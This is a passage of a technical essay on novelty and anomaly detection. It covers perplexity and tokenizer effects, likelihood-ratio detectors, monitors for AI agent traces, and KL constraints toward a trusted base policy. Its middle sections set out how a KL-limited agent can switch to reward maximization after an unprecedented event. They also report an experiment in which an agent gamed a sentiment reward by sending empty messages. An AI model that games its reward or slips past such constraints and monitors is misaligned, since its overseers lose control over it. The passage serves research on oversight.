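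### Learning a concept from five examples

Rathmanner and Hutter treat concept learning as sequence prediction. The machine receives a sequence of items, each followed by its label, and then predicts the label of a new item. After five good burritos and no bad ones, the simplest pattern is that the label is always "yes", so on a natural computer the method would probably accept every new item, including the poisoned burrito.

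The examples are more informative if they are random draws from the concept, as the size principle assumes. Under a rule with |*h*| equally likely members, naming one example takes log |*h*| bits. The best rule then minimizes

$$K(h) + n \log |h|$$

where *n* is the number of examples. Halving the size of the concept saves one bit per example, so with five examples it is worthwhile only if it adds fewer than five bits to the rule. The choice of programming language can easily make a bigger difference than that.

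If 7 is added to the guessing game's 3, 5, 13 and 19, encoding the five numbers as draws from the seven primes in that range, rather than from the nine odd numbers, saves 5 log(9/7), or 1.8 bits. In a language with a built-in command for primes, that saving can make the total description shorter under the primes rule. In a language where defining a prime takes 50 extra bits, the primes rule would give the shorter description only after 138 random draws, with repeats allowed.

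Longer descriptions of the same five examples don't solve this. An atom-by-atom record of five burritos would be long enough to make the constant negligible, but most of its bits would describe rice and beans. If half of the burritos allowed by the wider rule contained toxin, five toxin-free examples would still provide only five bits of evidence for excluding toxin.

Prior knowledge can help more. Suppose *P* gives burritos with botulinum toxin a total probability of 2<sup>−30</sup>. A positive test for the toxin then yields 30 bits of evidence against the burrito having come from *P*. If prior knowledge includes chemistry, describing the test might take 15 bits, and the domination theorem guarantees a deficiency of about 15 bits, apart from the constant. If the description takes 40 bits without that knowledge, the theorem guarantees nothing. The figure of 2<sup>−30</sup> also needs evidence,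 and a sample of five burritos can't show that a contaminant occurs once in a billion.

For such small samples, one could choose a limited language. In *LT²C²*, Romano, Sigman and Figueira (2013) designed one around operations that people find natural, such as printing and repeating. It is too weak to compress the digits of π, but a computer can calculate complexity in it exactly and quickly. When people tried to produce random sequences, their sequences were simpler by this measure than computer-generated random ones, and became more regular as they tired. Romano and colleagues obtained a usable measure for short data by giving up universality and choosing the patterns that people notice.

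## Probability under a language model or policy as a novelty score

Nobody can compute the shortest program for a text, but a trained predictor is a practical substitute. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The less probable a text's tokens are, the more novel the text is relative to that model. The same method applies to plans if a model predicts what a trusted person would do next.

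### Perplexity

The usual score for text is perplexity, the exponential of the model's average surprise per token. For a text with tokens *y*<sub>1</sub>, ..., *y<sub>n</sub>* that follows a prompt *u*, it is

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid u) = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid u, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)^{-1/n}$$

A token's surprise in bits is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to it. If every token has a probability of 1/8, the average surprise is 3 bits and the perplexity is 8.

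Perplexity depends on the model's training data. *How Surprising Is Historical Italian to Language Models?* (2026) compared historical texts with modernized versions that have the same meaning. Under a small 2024 model, seventeenth-century texts had on average 2.4 times the perplexity of their modern versions, and an academic text from 1687 had over 3.2 times. A model trained only on seventeenth-century books would presumably assign higher perplexity to the modern versions.

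The prompt matters too. "Add a bag of cement" is surprising in a burrito recipe, but not in instructions for laying a patio.

The score also depends on whether we add up the tokens' surprise or average it. A message of 10 tokens at 5 bits each totals 50 bits, while a report of 1,000 tokens at 2 bits each totals 2,000, so the report is more novel by the total and the message by the average. Averaging can also hide a short but important passage. Suppose a burrito recipe has 200 tokens with an average surprise of 2 bits, and someone adds a five-token instruction to include botulinum toxin, with a total surprise of 30 bits. The perplexity rises only from 4 to 4.3. A harmless recipe in old-fashioned language, with an average of 2.5 bits, has a perplexity of 5.7 and so counts as more novel than the poisoned one.

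### How the text is cut into tokens

The average also depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. *Ask a Local* (2025) points out that the second part of a word is easier to predict after the first, so models that split words into more tokens tend to have lower average perplexity. If a word has a surprisal of 8 bits as a single token, its perplexity is 256. If another model splits the word into two tokens with surprisals of 7 bits and 1 bit, the average is 4 bits and the perplexity is 16, although the total is still 8 bits.

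Many researchers therefore divide the total by the number of bytes in the text, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. *zip2zip* (2025) calls the resulting byte-level perplexity "vocabulary-agnostic". But Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show that the tokenizer still affects the score, because

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \times \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{token}}$$

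An untrained model that gives each of *V* tokens the same probability uses log *V* bits per token. A larger vocabulary encodes text in fewer tokens per byte but uses more bits per token, and these effects generally don't cancel. The untrained model's score is best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens for English web text, about 500 for Hindi and about 117,000 for Russian. Untrained models using two different published tokenizers, each with 200,000 tokens, differ by 0.88 bits per byte on the same English text.

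The reason is that developers build tokenizers from data, turning common strings into single tokens. Even with an untrained model, text made of those strings has fewer tokens and so counts as less surprising. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that when untrained models with different tokenizers make different predictions, no measure can have all three of these properties:

- With the tokenizer fixed, only the true distribution gets the best expected score.
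- Two systems that give every text the same probability get the same score.
- Untrained models get the same score whatever their tokenizer.

Bits per byte lacks the last property. This matters most when comparing models, but a detector that uses only one model still depends on which text its tokenizer treats as common.

The same text can also correspond to many token sequences. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) gives the example of "cat" with a space before it, which can be one token or several, and notes that the number of alternatives grows exponentially with the text's length. The model's probability for the text is the sum of the probabilities of all these sequences, but *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers usually score only the sequence the tokenizer would produce. *zip2zip++* (2026) sums the probabilities of equivalent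 ways of segmenting its compound tokens, which takes 1.6 times as much computation as ordinary perplexity.

### Many wordings for one meaning

Different wordings of the same answer create a similar problem, but no program can list them all. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how "computer" and "PC" can split the probability of a single answer. Suppose one answer has eight wordings with a probability of 0.05 each, and a rival answer has one wording with a probability of 0.1. The first answer has a total probability of 0.4, four times that of the rival, but each of its wordings has a surprise of 4.3 bits, compared with 3.3 bits for the rival. A detector that scores exact wordings would therefore rate every wording of the more likely answer as more novel than the rival.

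Sometimes the probability given to other wordings is too small to change the order of the listed answers. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) compares the probability outside the listed answers with the gap between the top two. If two listed answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, at most 0.1 remains for other wordings, which is less than the gap of 0.3, so the second answer can't overtake the first. In the earlier example, the gap is 0.05 and other wordings have a probability of 0.85, so they could change the order.

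Pooling the probabilities of wordings that share a meaning fixes this problem. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) computes a model's uncertainty over meanings instead of wordings, to detect when the model is making up arbitrary answers. The method samples several answers to a question and groups those that imply each other. One could score a single answer by the total probability of its group, which would give the likelier answer in the example above a surprise of 1.3 bits.

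Someone must still decide which wordings share a meaning. If a strict judge divides the eight wordings into four pairs, each pair has a probability of 0.1 and ties with the rival. If the judge treats all eight as different, the rival has the highest probability. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) criticizes mutual implication for separating answers that differ only in minor details, and groups similar answers instead. Because the method puts all linked answers in one group, a chain of similar answers can join very different ones, as Cuba linked Jamaica and Russia in Tversky's example. A series of recipes, each with a slightly longer heating time, could put a warm burrito and a burnt one in the same group. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) asks language models whether two answers are the same and uses a probability of one half as the cut-off,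 so the measure depends partly on the models' judgment.

Pooling also discards information about wording. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that if several texts lead to the same outcome, a score that depends only on outcomes can't identify the true distribution over exact texts. Two models might assign an answer the same total probability but divide it differently among the wordings. Ignoring that difference makes sense when judging whether an answer is unusual, but not when detecting a forged letter, where odd wording may be the only clue.

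### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

A ratio of two models can remove some of these effects. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, start with a general "base" model and train a copy further on normal text, which is called fine-tuning. Their novelty score is

$$S(x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)}{p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)}$$

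The base model is the background distribution. A long text or a rare word lowers both probabilities, and much of that effect cancels when the two are compared. The table gives the AUROC for a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters.

| Normal text | Unfamiliar text | Probability alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentences from film reviews | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | Full film reviews | 0.755 | 1.000 |
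| Requests to a digital assistant | Requests outside its scope | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Company emails (Enron) | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| Mobile text messages | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

The score of 0.008 means the ranking is almost perfectly reversed. The newsgroup posts are the normal cases, but they have lower total probability because they are much longer than the review sentences. Using the ratio corrects this completely.

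The likelihood ratio does worse than probability alone on mobile spam. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because spammers misspell words on purpose to avoid filters. The base model represents ordinary language, so it also gives these messages a low probability, which reduces the ratio. When they fine-tuned the base model on spam, the AUROC rose to 1.000, but this required examples of the spam to be detected.

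The ratio also did poorly on short questions. With a model fine-tuned on mathematics, its AUROCs for general-knowledge questions from two datasets were 0.21 and 0.13. Zhang and colleagues then had the fine-tuned model answer each question and scored the answer, which raised the AUROCs to 0.64 and 0.61. Scoring the answer *given* the question raised them further, to 0.74 and 0.75. With a legal model, however, scoring the answer alone produced 0.91 and 0.89 on the same two datasets, while scoring it given the question produced only 0.39 and 0.13. The best scoring method therefore depended on the model and its subject.

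### Scoring what agents do

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, often by calling software tools, so a monitor can check whether its sequence of actions is unusual. How improbable the agent's text is gives poor guidance, because free-form reasoning is always uncertain and fixed formatting almost never is. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) therefore pools the model's token probabilities into 17 actions (16 tool calls and a reply to the user), which is analogous to pooling text by meaning.

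Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, also reduce each step to one of a few named activities. They count how often one activity follows another and use these frequencies to calculate the surprise of new runs. A classifier that combined these surprise measures with other features, such as message length and error rate, predicted failed tasks with an AUROC of up to 0.941, and 0.799 on coding tasks. The classifier learned from labelled successes and failures, so these figures don't measure novelty alone.

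The researchers write rules for each dataset that define the list of activities. The results changed little between the levels of detail they tested, but any list leaves something out. If the list records only tool names, deleting a temporary file and deleting a customer database count as the same activity.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, detect failures using only successful runs as a reference. They measure how many standard deviations the network's internal activity before each action is from the average in those runs, and score a run by its most unusual step. On simulated customer-service tasks, this detected failures with an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.716 for counting the steps. Adjusting for transcript length lowered the 0.787 to 0.679, so part of the signal was that failed runs tend to be longer.

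A rival score based on the text of the run depended heavily on which language model played the customer. Its AUROC was 0.805 with one model and 0.547 with another, while the AUROC of the score based on internal activity changed only from 0.781 to 0.810. A text-based detector may therefore partly measure how the other party in the conversation writes.

Combining steps can hide an anomalous one, just as averaging tokens can. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) had this problem when it averaged the embeddings of all the steps in a run. Comparing the run with the assigned task worked better, but that method ignored the order of the steps and transferred poorly between formats.

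### Limiting how far a plan departs from a trusted policy

A novelty score can also constrain an agent while it learns. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action. In reinforcement learning, an agent adjusts its policy to get more reward, and may find strange ways to do so that its designers never wanted. A common safeguard, KL regularization, penalizes or limits the agent's departure from a trusted "base" policy. For a policy π and a base policy β, the departure over whole sequences of actions *a* is

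$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \beta) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}$$

KL divergence is the average of the log-ratio between the agent's probabilities and the base policy's. The forum proposal about burritos uses the term "bits of unnaturalness" for the maximum of the same log-ratio. If the base policy follows some plan one time in a thousand, an agent that always follows it has a KL divergence of about 10 bits. If the agent follows a plan that is impossible under the base policy, the divergence is infinite.

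The protection depends on the size of the budget. If a disaster has a probability of one in a billion under the base policy, an agent with a budget of 1 bit can raise that probability to about 4%, and an agent with 10 bits can raise it to about 36%. Other measures can be worse. For example, a 1% limit on the largest difference in probability lets the agent follow a plan 1% of the time even if the base policy would never do so.

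The base policy is usually a model that imitates people, and an agent can stay close to this imitator while doing things a person never would. Suppose a person would never press a certain button, but the imitator gives it a 1% chance. The imitator is still a good model of the person, since the KL divergence from the person's policy to the imitator's is only 0.015 bits. An agent that copies the imitator exactly uses none of its KL budget, but the divergence from the agent's policy to the person's is infinite.

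### A loophole after unprecedented events

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, prove that this gap can be large even for an ideal imitator. (This is Michael Cohen, who was not involved in Red PANDA.) Their imitator, ξ, mixes all computable models of behaviour. It initially gives more weight to models with shorter programs, following Solomonoff, then updates on a record of trusted people's actions.

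The theorem concerns an event *E* that has just happened for the first time. Let *U* be the agent's utility function, such as its total reward, and let *h* be the history so far. For any value *v* below the best achievable value, there is a policy π with an expected utility above *v* and

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \xi) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(h)) \text{ bits}$$

where *K* is Kolmogorov complexity and *d* is a constant. (The paper prints the right side divided by log 2, but its proof gives this tighter bound.) The proof has four steps:

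1. Take any model ν of how people behave. Build a twin that makes the same predictions until *E* happens and then follows a near-optimal policy for *U*.
2. The twin's program needs only a limited amount of extra code, to recognize *E*, calculate *U* and search for a policy that is good enough. Call the extra length Δ. It is at most the sum on the right of the formula.
3. The twin's initial weight is therefore at least 2<sup>−Δ</sup> times that of ν. Since the two make identical predictions before *E*, no amount of earlier data changes this ratio.
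4. Every model has such a twin, so after *E* at least a share 2<sup>−Δ</sup> of the imitator's total weight favours the near-optimal policy. An agent that switches to this policy pays at most Δ bits.

The twin is a behavioural version of grue. The hypotheses "acts like a person" and "acts like a person until *E*, then maximizes reward" fit the record equally well, so only their prior probabilities distinguish them.

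The bound covers everything the agent does after *E*. If Δ is 50 bits and the agent takes a million actions, the average is 0.00005 bits per action, so a per-action limit that looks strict may allow a complete change of behaviour. The agent can also imitate people while it waits for a suitable event, which adds almost nothing to the total.

More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events still to come, and this happens extremely slowly. Even after 999,999 steps, the event "step 1,000,000" is new and easy to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

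The theorem matters less if Δ is larger than the budget. The last term of the bound stays small even though the probability of a long history is a tiny number with many digits. Because *v* can vary slightly, the product needs only about ten significant binary digits and an exponent to bring *v* within 0.2% of the maximum. Even for a history with a probability of about 2<sup>−1,000,000,000</sup>, the exponent takes only about 30 bits plus some overhead. The other terms depend on the programming language, and Cohen and colleagues don't calculate Δ for any real system. A tight enough budget could still rule the policy out, but the agent would be less capable. Cohen and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that near-maximal reward is dangerous, on the grounds that an advanced agent might get the most reward by taking control of the reward signal.

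### The silent teacher

Real language models aren't ideal Bayesian imitators, so Cohen and colleagues ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open model from 2023. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. A separate program judged how positive the student's replies were, and the agent's reward depended on that judgment. Mixtral was also the base policy, and the agent had a total KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits) for a 256-token conversation.

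With the larger budget, the agent learned to send empty messages. The student then tended to send empty replies too, which the sentiment program rated as neutral, 0.5 out of 1. The agent used much of its budget on the first few messages, after which silence was the predictable continuation and used very little of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With the smaller budget, the agent used nearly all of it on moving towards silence and only partly succeeded.

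A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 in probability. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent behaved less like a human than its budget seemed to allow. GPT-3.5, another language model, compared transcripts and chose the base model's teacher over the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time and over the 20-nat agent 88.7%.

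Doubling the length of the conversation without increasing the total budget halved the average budget per token, but the share of empty messages stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents. This result supports limiting the total divergence rather than the average per token.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. It confirms that an agent allowed only a small divergence from an imitator can start simple, unusual behaviour and then continue it with little further divergence. It doesn't test the claim that near-optimal policies are simple because they are optimal, since silence is simple for other reasons. The evidence also comes from only six trained agents in one artificial task, after the researchers discarded a seventh that had learned to get much less reward.

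### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different base policy, which they summarize as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The imitator keeps a set of the most plausible models of the trusted person, and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of them gives it:

$$\nu_\alpha(a \mid h) = \min_{\nu \,\in\, M_\alpha} \nu(a \mid h)$$

The number α determines how plausible a model must be to stay in the set *M<sub>α</sub>*. If three equally weighted models in the set give an action probabilities of 20%, 5% and 0%, an ordinary Bayesian imitator gives it 8.3% and this imitator gives it 0%. When the models disagree, this imitator's action probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that it asks a person for help. For example, a model and its reward-maximizing twin would disagree after an unprecedented event, so if both are in the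 set, the imitator would often ask for help.

If the set contains the true model of the person, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. Any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is therefore within the same budget of the person. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that the true model stays in the set with probability at least 1 − δ if α is less than δ times that model's prior weight. The cубed probability of asking for help has a finite sum over all time, so requests eventually become rare.

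But the prior weight again depends on a programming language. If the program for the person's behaviour takes 1,000 bits, α must be below δ × 2<sup>−1,000</sup>. The set could then include a huge number of models, and the imitator might need help with almost everything for a long time. Nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test it. They suggest a group of separately trained models might be a first step. But they are reluctant to rely on such a group where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the plausible models.

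## Whether more data and richer features remove the need to choose

Many of the failures described so far involved small datasets or crude features, so training a larger network on more data might help. If the network's features recorded everything that could matter about a case, nobody would have to choose them. The survey *Foundation Models for Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes large pretrained networks as particularly well suited to anomaly detection because they can model complex patterns. But Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023) argue in *No Free Lunch* that each attribute a detector takes into account makes it less sensitive to the others.

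Recent results in image anomaly detection support optimism about richer features. Hoshen (2023) reports in *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* that the best AUROC on the one-class version of CIFAR-10 rose from around 65% to nearly 99% in five years, mostly because of better features. In *Anomaly Detection Requires Better Representations*, Reiss, Cohen and colleagues (2022) scored images by their nearest neighbours, using features from DINO, a network that learns from unlabelled photographs. This simple method reached 97.1%, and 98.4% after further training on the normal images.

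### Why extra attributes weaken a signal

Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen illustrate the problem with stones in a mine. One stone may be the largest, another the hardest and a third the softest. The more properties an explorer considers, the less any one of these stones stands out.

Their mathematical version gives each case *d* independent attributes. For normal cases, each attribute follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Anomalies are the same except that their first attribute is higher by Δ on average. The detector knows the normal distribution exactly and flags the cases with the lowest density, which here are those farthest from the average. The result follows in four steps:

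1. The squared distance of a normal case from the average is a sum of *d* squared attributes. It has a mean of *d* and a standard deviation of √(2*d*).
2. For an anomaly, the mean is *d* + Δ². The standard deviation is √(2*d* + 4Δ²), which is almost the same as before when *d* is large.
3. The two means are therefore Δ²/√(2*d*) standard deviations apart. This gap shrinks as *d* grows, because Δ² stays the same while the other attributes add more random variation.
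4. If the threshold is *y* standard deviations above the normal mean, then for large *d*

$$\text{detection rate} - \text{false-alarm rate} \approx \frac{\Delta^2}{\sqrt{2d}} \cdot \frac{e^{-y^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

The margin over chance therefore falls in proportion to 1/√*d*. The table shows the exact detection rates for Δ = 3 with 5% false alarms. The last column is for a different detector, which flags a case when its most extreme attribute exceeds a threshold.

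| Attributes | Gap between means, in standard deviations | Detected by distance | Detected by most extreme attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 85% | 85% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 49% | 60% |
| 100 | 0.64 | 16% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 0.064 | 5.7% | 11% |

Flagging cases at random would detect 5% of the anomalies. More normal examples wouldn't help, because the detector already has the normal distribution. Knowing which attribute to check would help, because a detector that used only that attribute would catch 85% of the anomalies, however many other attributes there were.

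The last column shows that the 1/√*d* rate applies to distance from the average, not to every score. But a detector that looks for one extreme attribute works only if the anomaly is concentrated in one attribute. If a shift of the same overall size is spread evenly over 100 attributes, at 0.3 each, this detector catches 8% of anomalies instead of 35%, while the distance detector still catches 16%, so choosing a score also means favouring some anomalies over others.

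### Information that a distance fails to use

Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen found the same pattern in the Pima dataset, which has eight attributes for each patient, such as glucose level, age and number of pregnancies. Healthy patients counted as normal and patients with diabetes as anomalies. The researchers added attributes to a nearest-neighbour detector in order of relevance. Performance improved up to four attributes and fell with each one after that. Someone with data only from healthy patients couldn't have worked out this order, because it depends on what distinguishes people with diabetes.

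Their larger experiments used computer-generated cars seen from different angles (Cars3D), posed faces (RaFD) and the CelebA portraits. Each test treated one value of an attribute, such as one facial expression, as normal and the other values as anomalies. The researchers compared a nearest-neighbour detector with a linear probe, a simple classifier that used the same features but also learned from labelled anomalies. The table gives the AUROC with DINO features.

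| Attribute | Nearest neighbours | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Car model (Cars3D) | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Camera elevation (Cars3D) | 77.4% | 83.7% |
| Horizontal camera angle (Cars3D) | 91.1% | 97.3% |
| Identity (RaFD) | 100% | 100% |
| Head angle (RaFD) | 99.9% | 100% |
| Expression (RaFD) | 60.0% | 89.2% |
| Hair colour (CelebA) | 58.5% | 87.1% |
| Hair style (CelebA) | 55.3% | 84.6% |
| Beard style (CelebA) | 60.6% | 94.2% |

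The features contained a lot of information about expressions, hair and beards, but the distances between them barely reflected it. The probe used labelled anomalies, so the gap measures how much a user could gain by knowing what to look for. The networks were fairly small by current standards, and larger ones might do better.

In a harder version of the test, all values but one were normal. The researchers gave one method a hint by training it to recognize the values of the relevant attribute among the normal images. Its average AUROC was 83.3% on Cars3D, 90.2% on RaFD and 61.9% on CelebA, compared with 76.2%, 84.2% and 55.2% for the best methods without a hint. With a hint about the wrong attribute, its averages fell to 64.3%, 76.0% and 57.2%, which were worse than the best methods without a hint on Cars3D and RaFD.

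### Different outliers need different features

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured how much irrelevant features worsen detection. They took four networks trained on ImageNet and used Mahalanobis distance to detect images from ImageNet-OOD (new object categories), a set of textures, and iNaturalist (nature photographs). They then used the normal images and the outliers to find the main directions in which the features varied, and kept the number of directions that gave the best detection. This raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average.

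An ordinary detector can't make this selection, because it has no outliers to learn from. The selection also didn't transfer to other kinds of outliers. With one network, keeping 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of those images but worsened detection of textures and nature photographs.

In other cases, the features lack the relevant information altogether. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy. This task didn't require features that separate cats from dogs. When the researchers used the network's features to detect dogs, the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance.

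Larger networks reduced both problems but did not remove them. The researchers tested 12 networks, including the largest version of DINOv2, a successor to DINO trained on internet-scale data. Even with its features, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of both ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC, and the best detector without access to outliers scored lower still.

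A further comparison of 54 networks suggests that some of the gains came from networks having already seen the anomalies during pretraining. Detection generally improved with ImageNet accuracy, but above about 75% accuracy it depended more on the pretraining data. Detection improved sharply for networks pretrained on the larger ImageNet collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its "new" categories.

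One popular novelty score measures how unsure a model is because it has seen too few examples. As Li and colleagues added normal training images of airplanes, dogs and trucks, that uncertainty shrank and the model became worse at detecting other things.

A more accurate model of the normal data doesn't guarantee better detection. Li and colleagues give an example in which normal values follow a bell curve around 0 and anomalies follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Ranking cases by the exact density of the normal data gives an AUROC of 0.86, while treating higher values as more novel gives 0.92. If the anomalies were centred on −2 instead, the density would still give 0.86, but treating higher values as more novel would give 0.08. A user has to know which side the anomalies lie on to benefit from the simpler rule.

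### Evidence that larger networks help

*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for the optimists. The study used features from pretrained networks without further training or labels. The normal images came from 200 ImageNet categories, and the anomalies from two difficult collections of other categories, SSB-hard and NINCO. With Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC rose across three increasing sizes of the DINOv3 network, from 0.714 to 0.795 to 0.865 on SSB-hard and from 0.700 to 0.800 to 0.908 on NINCO.

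The choice of detector also mattered less as the networks grew. Barkley and colleagues compared Mahalanobis distance with a detector that uses the local shape of the distribution. The difference between the two detectors' average AUROCs on these two collections fell from 0.093 with the smallest network to 0.005 with the largest. The trend was similar for language models.

These results don't contradict the toy theorem. The margin in the theorem is proportional to Δ²/√*d*, where Δ is the shift that an anomaly produces and *d* is the number of features, so a network with 16 times as many features does better if Δ more than doubles. Larger networks can therefore keep improving at detecting the kinds of difference that their new features emphasize.

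Richer features may not improve detection of every kind of novelty. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the AUROC for CIFAR-100 images rose from 0.864 with the smallest DINOv3 to 0.970 with the largest, but for house numbers it fell from 0.997 to 0.983. That drop is small, and the result is still far better than the reversed ranking from pixel densities. A more important limitation is that none of the tests measured whether the same features also reveal an unusual camera angle or facial expression. The image tests used new categories or images from a different dataset, and the language tests used unfamiliar requests or texts from other sources.

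### Whether pretrained features are a good default

These results support a good reply to the no-free-lunch argument. The toy model lets irrelevant attributes accumulate without limit, but most attributes of a photograph never matter to anyone. Networks trained on photographs that people chose to take may emphasize many of the differences people care about. Their features could then be a sensible default for most purposes, even if no features are ideal for every one.

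Learning theory does not rule out this reply. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that learning to detect unfamiliar data is impossible under some conditions, but note that those conditions may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that such learning becomes possible under extra assumptions, such as that normal and unfamiliar cases never overlap and that the density of one group is suitably smooth. Hoshen also accepts that prior knowledge can overcome the problem in many industrial settings, where engineers know how their systems tend to fail.

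However, a default is still a choice, and the people who train a network make much of that choice before they know how the network will be used. Many networks learn to give a picture and its mirror image similar features. This helps them recognize animals, but a detector built on those features could miss a label printed backwards.

The training task can matter as much as the data. *Anomaly Detection Requires Better Representations* compares DINO with a masked autoencoder, a network that learns by filling in hidden parts of images. The masked autoencoder's features did well on standard tests with labelled data, but images close together in its feature space tended to share colours rather than content. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 78.1%, compared with 97.1% for DINO. In the same paper, learned features did not help with tables of numbers, where columns can mean anything. Nearest neighbours had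 an average AUROC of 90.2% with the original columns and at most 89.4% with learned features.

A default can also fail when the setting changes. On MVTec-AD, the product photographs discussed earlier, the best methods reach an AUROC of up to 99.9%, but the products appear in controlled positions. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced the backgrounds with random textures. Popular detectors then scored 1.7 to 16 percentage points lower, and their ranking sometimes changed. *Foundation Visual Encoders Are Secretly Few-Shot Anomaly Detectors* (2025) reports good results with pretrained features, but its detector missed a defect in a screw lying at an unfamiliar angle and sometimes flagged stains on the platform under a circuit board.

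*Kaputt* (2025) provides a much harder test, with photographs of more than 48,000 retail items in random poses. Methods not trained on this dataset's defects reached an AUROC of at most 57.0%, while a network trained on thousands of labelled defects reached 94.3%. One of the weaker methods, PatchCore, compares small patches of each image with reference photographs. Of 50 false alarms examined, 42 came from harmless differences between the item and its references, such as pose or packaging. The comparison puts novelty detectors at a disadvantage, because each item had at most three reference photographs. The general-purpose models tested were also from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

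### What would settle the disagreement

Some conflicts would remain however good the features became. *Anomaly Detection Requires Better Representations* describes two hypothetical companies that monitor cars, one looking for new car models and the other for unusual driving. Suppose both test a detector on the same recordings, which show either new models driven normally or familiar models driven oddly. Each company's anomalies are the other's normal cases, so the two AUROCs for any single novelty score must add up to 1, and a score that gets 0.9 for the first company gets 0.1 for the second. More data can't change this, though the same network could serve both companies if each specified which differences to use.

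Researchers could directly test how often real purposes conflict like this by running a series of increasingly large networks on the attributes in Cars3D, RaFD and CelebA, with the same nearest-neighbour score throughout. If the gap between that score and a linear probe closed for expressions and hair styles as well as for car models, choosing features by hand would be unnecessary for many purposes. If detection of new objects kept improving while the other gaps stayed open, the results would support Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen. The test would be more convincing if people with many different jobs named the anomalies only after the researchers had fixed the features and the score.

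Hoshen proposes the harder challenge of finding the most anomalous image in ImageNet, with no separate set of normal images and no stated purpose. If networks with different training consistently picked the same few images, and people who hadn't seen those results picked them too, that would be good evidence for a shared default. Agreement between the networks alone would be weaker evidence, because they might share a bias towards unusual objects.

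## Whether "conservative" means anything before a representation is chosen, and who chooses

A conservative concept is supposed to cover as few cases as possible, and part of that requirement makes sense without any features, distances or background. If every case that falls under one rule also falls under another, the first rule is at least as narrow, however anyone describes or weights the cases. In the guessing game, the examples 3, 5, 13 and 19 all lie inside "primes from 3 to 19". That rule lies inside "odd numbers from 3 to 19", which lies inside "all odd numbers". For any measure μ,

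$$A \subseteq B \;\Rightarrow\; \mu(A) \le \mu(B)$$

Changing the weights therefore can't reverse this order. It can only produce a tie, if the numbers that separate two rules get no weight.

### Rules that only overlap

"All odd primes" and "odd numbers from 3 to 19" overlap, but neither contains the other, because 23 is only in the first and 9 is only in the second. Which is smaller depends on the weights, as the earlier calculation with the size principle showed.

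Counting can't show which of two overlapping rules is broader when both cover infinitely many numbers. The rule "exactly 3 away from a multiple of 8" covers 3, 5, 11, 13, 19, 21 and so on, including every answer in the game. It overlaps with "all odd primes", but it includes 21, which isn't prime, and leaves out 7, which is. The two rules could be compared by density, the long-run share of a list of the whole numbers that each one covers. In the usual order, the multiples-of-8 rule is broader, with a density of 1/4 against zero for the primes. But if the list has the odd primes in every second place and the remaining numbers in the gaps, both in increasing order, the primes are broader, with a density of 1/2 against 3/8.

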